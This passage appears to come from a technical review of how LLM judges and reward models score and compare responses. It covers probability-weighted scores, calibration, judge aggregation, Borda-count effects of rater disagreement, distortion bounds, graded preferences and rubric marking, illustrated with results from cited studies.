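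A difference in accuracy may also matter little for training. Gondara and colleagues used one judge's verdicts in each format to select training data, and trained 66 small models on the results. Selected data generally produced better models than random data. The researchers detected no consistent difference between formats, even though the examples selected with each were largely different. They could have missed differences in win rate of less than about 3 to 5 percentage points.

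### Using more than the top score

Many ties disappear if researchers use the probabilities behind a judge's score. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each possible score, but usually reports only one. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains how choosing the most probable score discards information. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities:

| | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Most probable | Average |
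|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0% | 60% | 40% | 7 | 7.4 |
| Response B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 7 | 6.6 |

Both responses get a 7, although the judge leans towards a higher score for A. The probability-weighted average keeps that difference.

Wang and colleagues found that averaging over the judge's possible outputs was more accurate than taking the most probable one in 92 of 120 tests, covering both scoring and comparing. On RewardBench, averaging raised Llama-3.1-8B's scoring accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%. The most probable scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the average scores picked the right response in 69% of those. If a tie counts as half correct, resolving these ties adds $0.35\times(0.69-0.5)$, or about 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained.

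Asking a judge to reason before scoring can reduce the benefit of averaging over its possible scores. In the same study, reasoning made the judges more certain of one score, so the average differed less from the most probable score. The averages were usually more accurate without reasoning. When a commercial model doesn't reveal its token probabilities, researchers can estimate the average by asking for many scores, but this costs more.

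### Training a scoring judge on comparisons

Some tasks require a verdict on a single response, with no alternative to compare it with. For example, an AI agent might need a judge to approve each step before it continues. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to train a judge of single responses.

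The researchers start with responses that have a yes-or-no label, such as whether an answer contains a hallucination. For each response, a model writes a similar one that answers the same request but should have the opposite label. A second model checks the pair in both orders, and the researchers keep the pair only if both verdicts match the intended labels. They then train the judge on single responses and on pairs. The pairs help show which difference determines the label, because the two responses should be alike in other ways.

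The researchers tested this by having Qwen3-8B judge responses one at a time on six criteria. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives both labels equal weight.

| Training data | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single responses only | 87.9 |
| Both | 90.4 |

Training on pairs alone hardly helped, which suggests that the judge needed labelled single responses to learn where to set the cutoff. Adding pairs to the single responses improved its results on all six criteria, but the combined data also contained more responses, so these results alone don't show how much of the gain came from the comparison format.

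### Combining several judges

Averaging several judges' verdicts reduces the effect of their independent errors, but gives poor judges as much influence as good ones. Qian and colleagues instead estimate each judge's reliability from the comparisons themselves. They add a discrimination parameter for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model, as *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* does. They write this parameter as $1/\sigma_k$.

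A judge with a small $\sigma_k$ makes sharp distinctions that fit a single ranking. For a quality gap of 1, a judge with $\sigma_k=0.5$ should prefer the better response 88% of the time, and one with $\sigma_k=2$ only 62% of the time. When the model estimates the qualities, it multiplies each judge's prediction errors by $1/\sigma_k$, so the first judge's errors count four times as much as the second's. Only the ratios between the judges' $\sigma_k$ values matter, because doubling every quality and every $\sigma_k$ leaves the predictions unchanged.

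Qian and colleagues tested eight small judges on 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, averaging the probabilities from both orders. They compared the judges' rankings with human scores for four qualities. The average rank correlation was 0.452 when they averaged the judges' win probabilities, 0.494 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 0.505 with the reliability weights.

The panel of eight was hardly more accurate than the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, which reached 0.504. The advantage of the weights is that they can be used to identify trustworthy judges without human labels. A judge's estimated reliability correlated at 0.72 with its agreement with people and at 0.90 with how rarely its preferences formed cycles.

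However, the weights can't correct a bias that most of the judges share. Models can agree closely with each other and still disagree with people. When Alali and colleagues' judges compared the coherence of replies to the same message, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but OLMo had a kappa of only 0.21 with the experts.

### When the judge reports a probability

A judge can also report the chance that one response is better, which replaces the problem of scale calibration with one of probability calibration.

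Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to report the probability $p$ that raters would prefer response B. For each pair, let $y$ be 1 if a rater preferred B and 0 otherwise. The judge's reward was

$$1-(p-y)^2.$$

If 70% of raters prefer B and the judge reports a probability $p$ that a rater prefers B, its expected reward is $1-0.7(1-p)^2-0.3p^2$. Reporting 70% gives an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for 50% and 0.70 for 100%. The judge therefore gets the highest average reward by reporting the actual share of raters who prefer B, even though it sees only individual votes.

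The researchers trained on 50,000 prompts, each with one vote from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked to judge each pair from the viewpoint of a randomly chosen persona. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B on similar votes for new prompts. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual rates, after grouping similar predictions. Temperature scaling, a correction that takes less compute, divides the judge's log-odds by a constant.

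| Method | Calibration error | Agreement with majority | Same winner after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.087 | 78.9% | 80.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.083 | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| Trained with the reward | 0.088 | 87.1% | 89.3% |

Training made Gemma more accurate and less sensitive to order, but didn't reduce its calibration error. For Qwen-2.5-7B, training reduced that error from 0.169 to 0.102. The training data included every pair in both orders, which may explain much of the improvement in consistency. On a separate set of 1,000 pairs, Gemma's choice matched the majority of three human annotators 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. These agreement rates don't measure whether the judge's probabilities match the share of people who prefer each response.

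Ordinary scores can also be converted to probabilities, though this can't restore distinctions that the judge didn't make. Sood fitted a logistic curve to predict GPT-5's preferences from the gaps between GPT-4.1-nano's scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.1 corresponded to a 60% chance that the higher-scored response would win, and a gap of 0.5 to an 89% chance. The predictions had an average squared error of 0.223, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

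Good calibration doesn't protect a judge from misleading cues. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The researchers measured calibration on the original answers, and it may not hold for the rewritten ones.

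## What comparisons leave out and how scores supply it

A perfectly calibrated judge can give response A a 90% chance of beating response B even when both are unusable. The probability leaves out how good each response is on its own and how much the difference between them matters.

### Accepting or rejecting a single response

A response's absolute quality matters whenever someone has to accept or reject it. A safety filter has to block a dangerous answer even if the alternative was worse, and a teacher has to pass or fail an essay however it compares with others. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could report that neither response was valid, but Wang and colleagues excluded those judgements, so their reward models were not trained on the only option in the comparison task that recorded absolute quality.

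Training on ratings ties a reward model's outputs to an absolute level of quality. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), and its outputs typically stay in that range. Their best model, whose last stage of training used comparisons, gave responses in a standard benchmark rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, and no point in that range marks where a response becomes acceptable.

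### Choosing responses across prompts

A developer filtering training data may want the best 30% of responses to thousands of prompts. This requires comparing rewards across prompts, but comparisons within a prompt determine its rewards only up to a constant. To measure how much this matters, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026, *Poolwise*) pooled the responses to many prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and averaged the human ratings of those responses.

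Their first experiment changed how much a reward model learned about each prompt's level. Suppose a prompt has $n$ responses, and let $e_i$ be the reward of response $i$ minus its human rating. The usual squared-error loss then splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_i e_i^2=\frac1n\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

The first part of the loss measures errors in the differences between responses, and the second compares the prompt's mean reward $\bar r$ with its mean rating $\bar h$. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one version of the model with the full loss, one with the mean ratings shuffled among prompts, and one without the second part. They used 5,239 prompts from HelpSteer, an older dataset with four rated responses per prompt, and tested on 1,123 others. They trained each version five times at two model sizes.

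| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt accuracy, correct means | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| Within-prompt accuracy, no mean term | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Gain in selected helpfulness from correct means, compared with no mean term | 0.095 | 0.118 |
| Gain in selected helpfulness from correct means, compared with shuffled means | 0.122 | 0.111 |

The version without the mean term ordered responses to the same prompt most accurately, but the responses it selected were rated lower than those selected by the version with correct means. The gains from correct means are on a scale from 0 to 4 and appeared in every matched run.

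The model with the highest within-prompt accuracy is sometimes also the best at selection. When the researchers trained the larger model on pairs from HelpSteer2, the version with correct means was best at selection and had the highest accuracy (68.1%, against 66.4% with shuffled means and 65.0% without the mean term). This version may have had an advantage, because all the versions used settings tuned for it.

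### Subtracting the prompt's average

In theory, the constant for each prompt is arbitrary and could be removed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this with six existing reward models. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, they generated 12 reference responses, averaged their rewards, and subtracted that average from the rewards of the prompt's four rated responses. This can't change the order of responses to the same prompt, but it can change which 454 of the 1,512 rated responses pass the filter.

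| Reward model | Training data | Selected responses replaced | Change in average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 50% | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 50% | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B | Comparisons | 38% | −0.148 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | −0.066 |

Subtraction made selection worse for all six reward models. Random selection would have given an average helpfulness of 2.83, and the original rewards gave 3.20 to 3.33, so a loss of 0.333 cancels most of the benefit of filtering. Two Claude models used as judges also selected worse responses after subtraction, by 0.098 and 0.215 points. All six reward models did worse on a test of whether responses followed checkable instructions, and five of the six did worse on news summaries.

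The average reward of a prompt's reference responses reflects both the arbitrary constant and how well language models answer that prompt, so subtracting it also hides real differences in quality between prompts. After the subtraction, the filter took 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses and 28 to 91 more from the third with the worst-rated.

The models trained on comparisons therefore had useful information about level, although their loss didn't require it. Presumably a network that learns to recognise bad answers to one prompt partly recognises bad answers to others.

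That information is imperfect. In HelpSteer2, the human ratings hardly vary between prompts, but differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. Fixed cutoffs also transferred poorly from one dataset to the other. Cutoffs that kept 30% of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. A developer who needs a cutoff should set it using responses like those it will be applied to.

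Better selection didn't lead to a measurably better chatbot. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on data filtered with the original rewards and on data filtered after the subtraction. The two training sets shared a little under half of their examples, yet two LLM judges each split 51% to 49% between the resulting models. The test was too weak to show whether the subtraction helps training. Both models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the untrained base model, and the judges usually changed their verdicts when the order of the responses changed.

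### Strength of preference

Suppose two thirds of people prefer response A by 1 unit of benefit and one third prefer B by 10. A wins the vote. But choosing A instead of B changes the average benefit by

$$\tfrac23\times 1-\tfrac13\times 10=-2.67.$$

If everyone always votes for the response they prefer, the votes would be the same if B's supporters preferred it by only 0.1 units, but A would then be better on average.

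How consistently people choose can reveal some of the preference strength that comparisons leave out. If each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with these gaps, A's supporters pick it only 73% of the time, while B's supporters almost always pick B. A then wins 49% of comparisons, so B comes out slightly ahead. If people were three times as sensitive to the same differences, A's supporters would pick it 95% of the time and A would win 64% of comparisons, so these more consistent choices would reveal less about how strongly people prefer one option.

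### One developer, many prompts

How strongly a response is preferred matters even when everyone agrees on which response is better. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine a choice between two models. Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B improves the wording of two other answers, each improvement worth 0.2 units. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but Model A is far more useful.

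There is a proof that no training method can always find the best model from ordinal comparisons within prompts, which record only which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Suppose one model is better on prompt 1 and another is better on prompt 2, and two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better. One developer cares more about prompt 1 and the other about prompt 2, so they want different models. Their comparison data are identical, so any method trained on those data must choose the same model for both, and one developer gets the wrong model. The theorem concerns a single developer's priorities and holds even when raters agree.

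The Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose each response, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that similar choice rates can hide large differences in importance. An obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice would each lead nearly everyone to reject a response, so the two rates would be almost the same even though the medical advice matters far more. Most datasets also have only one judgement per pair, too few to measure such rates.

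Their alternative is to ask how much money an improvement is worth. Five labellers gave such amounts for pairs of responses, producing more than 25,000 judgements, and reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing. If $w$ is the amount for replacing response $y$ with $y'$, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2.$$

To train a policy, a developer needs to know how much improvements on different prompts are worth relative to each other. The absolute level of a response's reward isn't needed, because a constant added to the rewards of all responses to the same prompt cancels out. GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, which discards the relative worth of improvements across prompts even if the reward model has learned it correctly.

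Whitfill and Slocum applied this loss to DPO. In a small test, labellers chose between two models that differed on three prompts. The new method selected the labellers' preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In a simulation with exact reward gaps from an existing reward model, the new method raised the average reward 50% more than DPO did.

Training a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the labellers' amounts gave weaker results. The new method favoured the preferred response in 51.6% of held-out pairs and DPO in 51.1%, both barely better than chance. Weighting each pair by its amount raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style. One would expect this pattern if the amounts directed training towards larger improvements, but the labellers never had to pay, and people may state amounts they wouldn't spend.

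### What a reward model does with disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters disagree, Bradley-Terry training of a reward model combines their preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. The result assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair equally often.

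Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would get the highest reward. Raters who understand the method therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

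Borda count can also ignore a small group with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

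The rewards and the average benefits put responses in the same order when raters' differences act like the same kind of random noise for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons from an unlabelled mixture of raters can't determine the order of average benefit.

One proposed reward model outputs a distribution of rewards for each response, with a wide spread where raters' criteria seem to conflict. It was trained on a mixture of comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, an ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. The rate was 13.4% for the new model when it scored each response by the low end of its distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

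### How much benefit can comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the largest possible loss as a ratio they call distortion, which is the average benefit of the best policy divided by that of the policy a method produces. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average benefit they could have had. They assume that each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that each person's comparisons follow their own Bradley-Terry model with sensitivity $\beta$.

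If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many responses to choose from. The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Take $\beta=5$, and suppose that about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority almost always votes for the special response, and the majority votes against it only 62% of the time, so it wins exactly half its comparisons. All the other pairs are also evenly split. The data look like coin tosses, and no method can find the special response except by luck, although its average benefit is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

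| Sensitivity $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Smallest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The limits for RLHF apply when training does not penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. With the usual penalty, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with $\beta$. The reward model fits the most frequently compared pairs best and may misorder a rarely compared pair. If the starting policy almost never produces the popular response, training has to choose between the two misordered responses. Nash learning, which trains a policy to do at least as well as any permitted opponent, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the penalty.

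These worst cases were built to be difficult, so they don't estimate the loss in ordinary data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. They measured distortion by comparing each group's benefit with what its own best fixed choice would have given it. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off group. A method that could give different groups different coffees reduced this to 1.08. Knowing who the user is can recover some of what comparisons lose, especially if the members of a group share a favourite.

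### Whose unit of benefit?

One remedy is to ask people how strongly they prefer one response to another, but this requires one person's 10 to mean ten times as much as another person's 1. In the example with A and B, B is better on average only if a unit reported by its supporters is worth more than a fifth of a unit reported by A's supporters. Asking for differences removes each rater's shift but not the stretch $a_j$, which determines whose preference counts for more when raters are combined.

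Whitfill and Slocum argue that money is a natural common unit, and they also divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. But in the college example, a poor student may need the information about the grant more than anyone and still offer less money for it. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for this but also erases real differences in how much people care. If B's supporters cared ten times as much about every choice, the division would give them the same weight as everyone else, and A would win again.

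The distribution of the adjusted amounts had a single peak and few extreme values, which Whitfill and Slocum take as a sign that combining labellers caused no serious problem. But similar numbers can still mean different things to different people. Gölz and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that everyone's benefits already lie on one scale from 0 to 1.

Raters can also easily exaggerate how strong their preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise Borda count for giving too little weight to strong preferences, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. These objections are weaker when a developer sets the priorities and asks raters only to apply them, because the developer can then define what a unit on the scale means.

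### Graded comparisons

A cheaper way to record strength is to ask whether one response is slightly better, better or much better. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let $m$ be 1, 2 or 3 for the three grades. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with two that use the grade:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(\Delta-m),\qquad L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(\Delta).$$

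The margin loss, introduced with the Llama 2 models, requires a larger reward gap between the two responses when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, $m$, which is equivalent to repeating the pair $m$ times. For a reward gap of 2, the two losses have these values:

| Loss | Slightly better | Much better |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.13 | 0.13 |
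| Margin | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Scaled | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The two losses treat disagreement differently. Suppose two thirds of raters call A slightly better and one third call B much better. The scaled loss gives B 60% of the total weight, so B gets the higher reward. The margin loss is lowest when A, the majority's choice, has a reward about 1 point higher than B's. This case would not arise in Wang and colleagues' data, because they dropped pairs on which the grades differed this much. Before that filtering, annotators agreed only moderately on the grades, with a weighted kappa of 0.49.

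The dataset has both ratings and comparisons of the same responses, so it allows a fair test of the two formats. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter models and tested them on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
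| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7% |

Ratings and scaled comparisons did about equally well, and using both was slightly better, though each accuracy comes from a single benchmark. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the annotations.

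RewardBench tests only whether a model can pick the better response to a prompt, so it can't show whether training on ratings helps a model judge how good a response is on an absolute scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that it did help smaller models trained on HelpSteer2. Their rating-trained and comparison-trained models ordered held-out pairs almost equally well (74.5% and 74.8% accuracy). But when they used the models to filter responses across prompts, people had rated the rating-trained model's selections 0.18 points higher than the comparison-trained model's.

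### Reward models for ordered grades

The margins and weights in these losses are guesses. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that no model of how people assign grades lies behind them, and that developers have to tune them again whenever the grades change. They treat the grades as ordered categories and learn the boundaries between them from the data. If a grade covers reward gaps between the boundaries $\zeta$ and $\zeta'$, its probability is

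$$\operatorname{sigmoid}(\zeta'-\Delta)-\operatorname{sigmoid}(\zeta-\Delta).$$

Suppose the boundaries are at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and A's reward is 1 point higher than B's.

| A much better | A slightly better | Equal | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 35% | 20% | 14% | 5% |

Afsharrad and colleagues propose two losses for graded preferences. One is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's grade. The other adds up penalties over all the boundaries between grades, so confusing "much better" with "much worse" is penalized more than confusing it with "slightly better". They report that these losses match or outperform older ones on tests of chat, reasoning and safety.

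Their models also predicted the grade to within one step about 85% of the time. Grades cluster in the middle, which makes it easier to get this close. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, always guessing "equal" would be within one step of the combined grade about 55% of the time. The learned boundaries are the same for all annotators, so they don't correct for differences in how people use the grades.

Grades of this kind compare two responses but still don't show how good either one is. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* applies the ordered categories to single responses instead. Its model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response has the higher rating. Suppose the chosen response is equally likely to be a 3 or a 4, and the rejected one a 2 or a 3. The chosen response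 then has a 75% probability of having the higher rating. Raising all these ratings by 3 points leaves that probability unchanged, so pairs alone don't determine how high the ratings should be.

To fix this, the researchers label some responses good, normal or bad, and train the model to put its probability in the matching part of the scale. They can mix these examples with ordinary pairs, so they don't have to label everything. The labels had little effect on benchmark accuracy. Averaged over three benchmarks, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size, but on RewardBench it fell by 0.2 to 2.4 points at all four sizes. These benchmarks measure how well models choose between responses, so they are a poor test of labels meant to make the level of the scores more accurate. PPAINT similarly used a few agreed ratings as anchors for its comparisons.

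### Scoring against a written rubric

A rubric is meant to give every rater the same scale by stating what earns each point. It also sets in advance how much each error counts. If it deducts two marks for a missing step and one for an arithmetic slip, everyone who follows it has to treat the missing step as twice as serious.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and LLM judges apply such rubrics. It uses 224 high-school students' answers to 14 mathematics problems, marked by experts. A second person marked 50 of the answers again without seeing the original marks. The two markers gave the same mark to 82% of these answers and never differed by 2 marks or more. This is much closer agreement than in most comparisons of chatbot answers, but mathematics problems with worked solutions are easier to mark consistently than open-ended writing.

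Mao and colleagues gave four LLM judges the same problems, reference solutions and rubrics, and measured how far each judge's marks were from the experts'. They did no training.

| Judge | Exact mark, student answers | Off by 2 or more, student answers | Mean squared error, student answers | Exact mark, LLM-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 2.67 | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 2.96 | 67.6% |
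| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 5.28 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 7.57 | 37.4% |

The judges were much less accurate than the second human marker, and all four did worse on students' answers than on LLM-written answers to the same problems. A test on LLM-written answers alone would have made the judges look more reliable than they were. Newer models may do better.

The researchers examined the 64 answers on which Gemini's mark was furthest from the experts'. In 26, the main problem was how severely to treat an error. Gemini often gave partial credit for work after a mistake when the rubric allowed none. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. So a written rubric doesn't guarantee scale calibration, and developers still need to check a judge's marks against human marks on the kind of answers it will score.

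### Matching the data to the decision

| Decision | Information needed | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of $n$ responses to a prompt | The order of those responses | Comparisons, or scores fine enough to avoid ties |
| Filtering responses to many prompts | The order of responses across prompts | Ratings of single responses, or comparisons with ratings added to set each prompt's level |
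| Passing or failing one response | Its level relative to a fixed standard | Rubric scores or acceptable/unacceptable labels, with the cutoff checked on similar responses |
| Ranking models by how often people prefer them | Win rates over a stated mix of prompts and users | Comparisons |
| Ranking models by average benefit | The size of differences, on one scale for all prompts and users | Ratings or strengths of preference on a common scale |
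| Training a policy | The size of differences within each prompt, in units comparable across prompts; no levels | Comparisons if improvements matter about equally, otherwise graded preferences or stated values |
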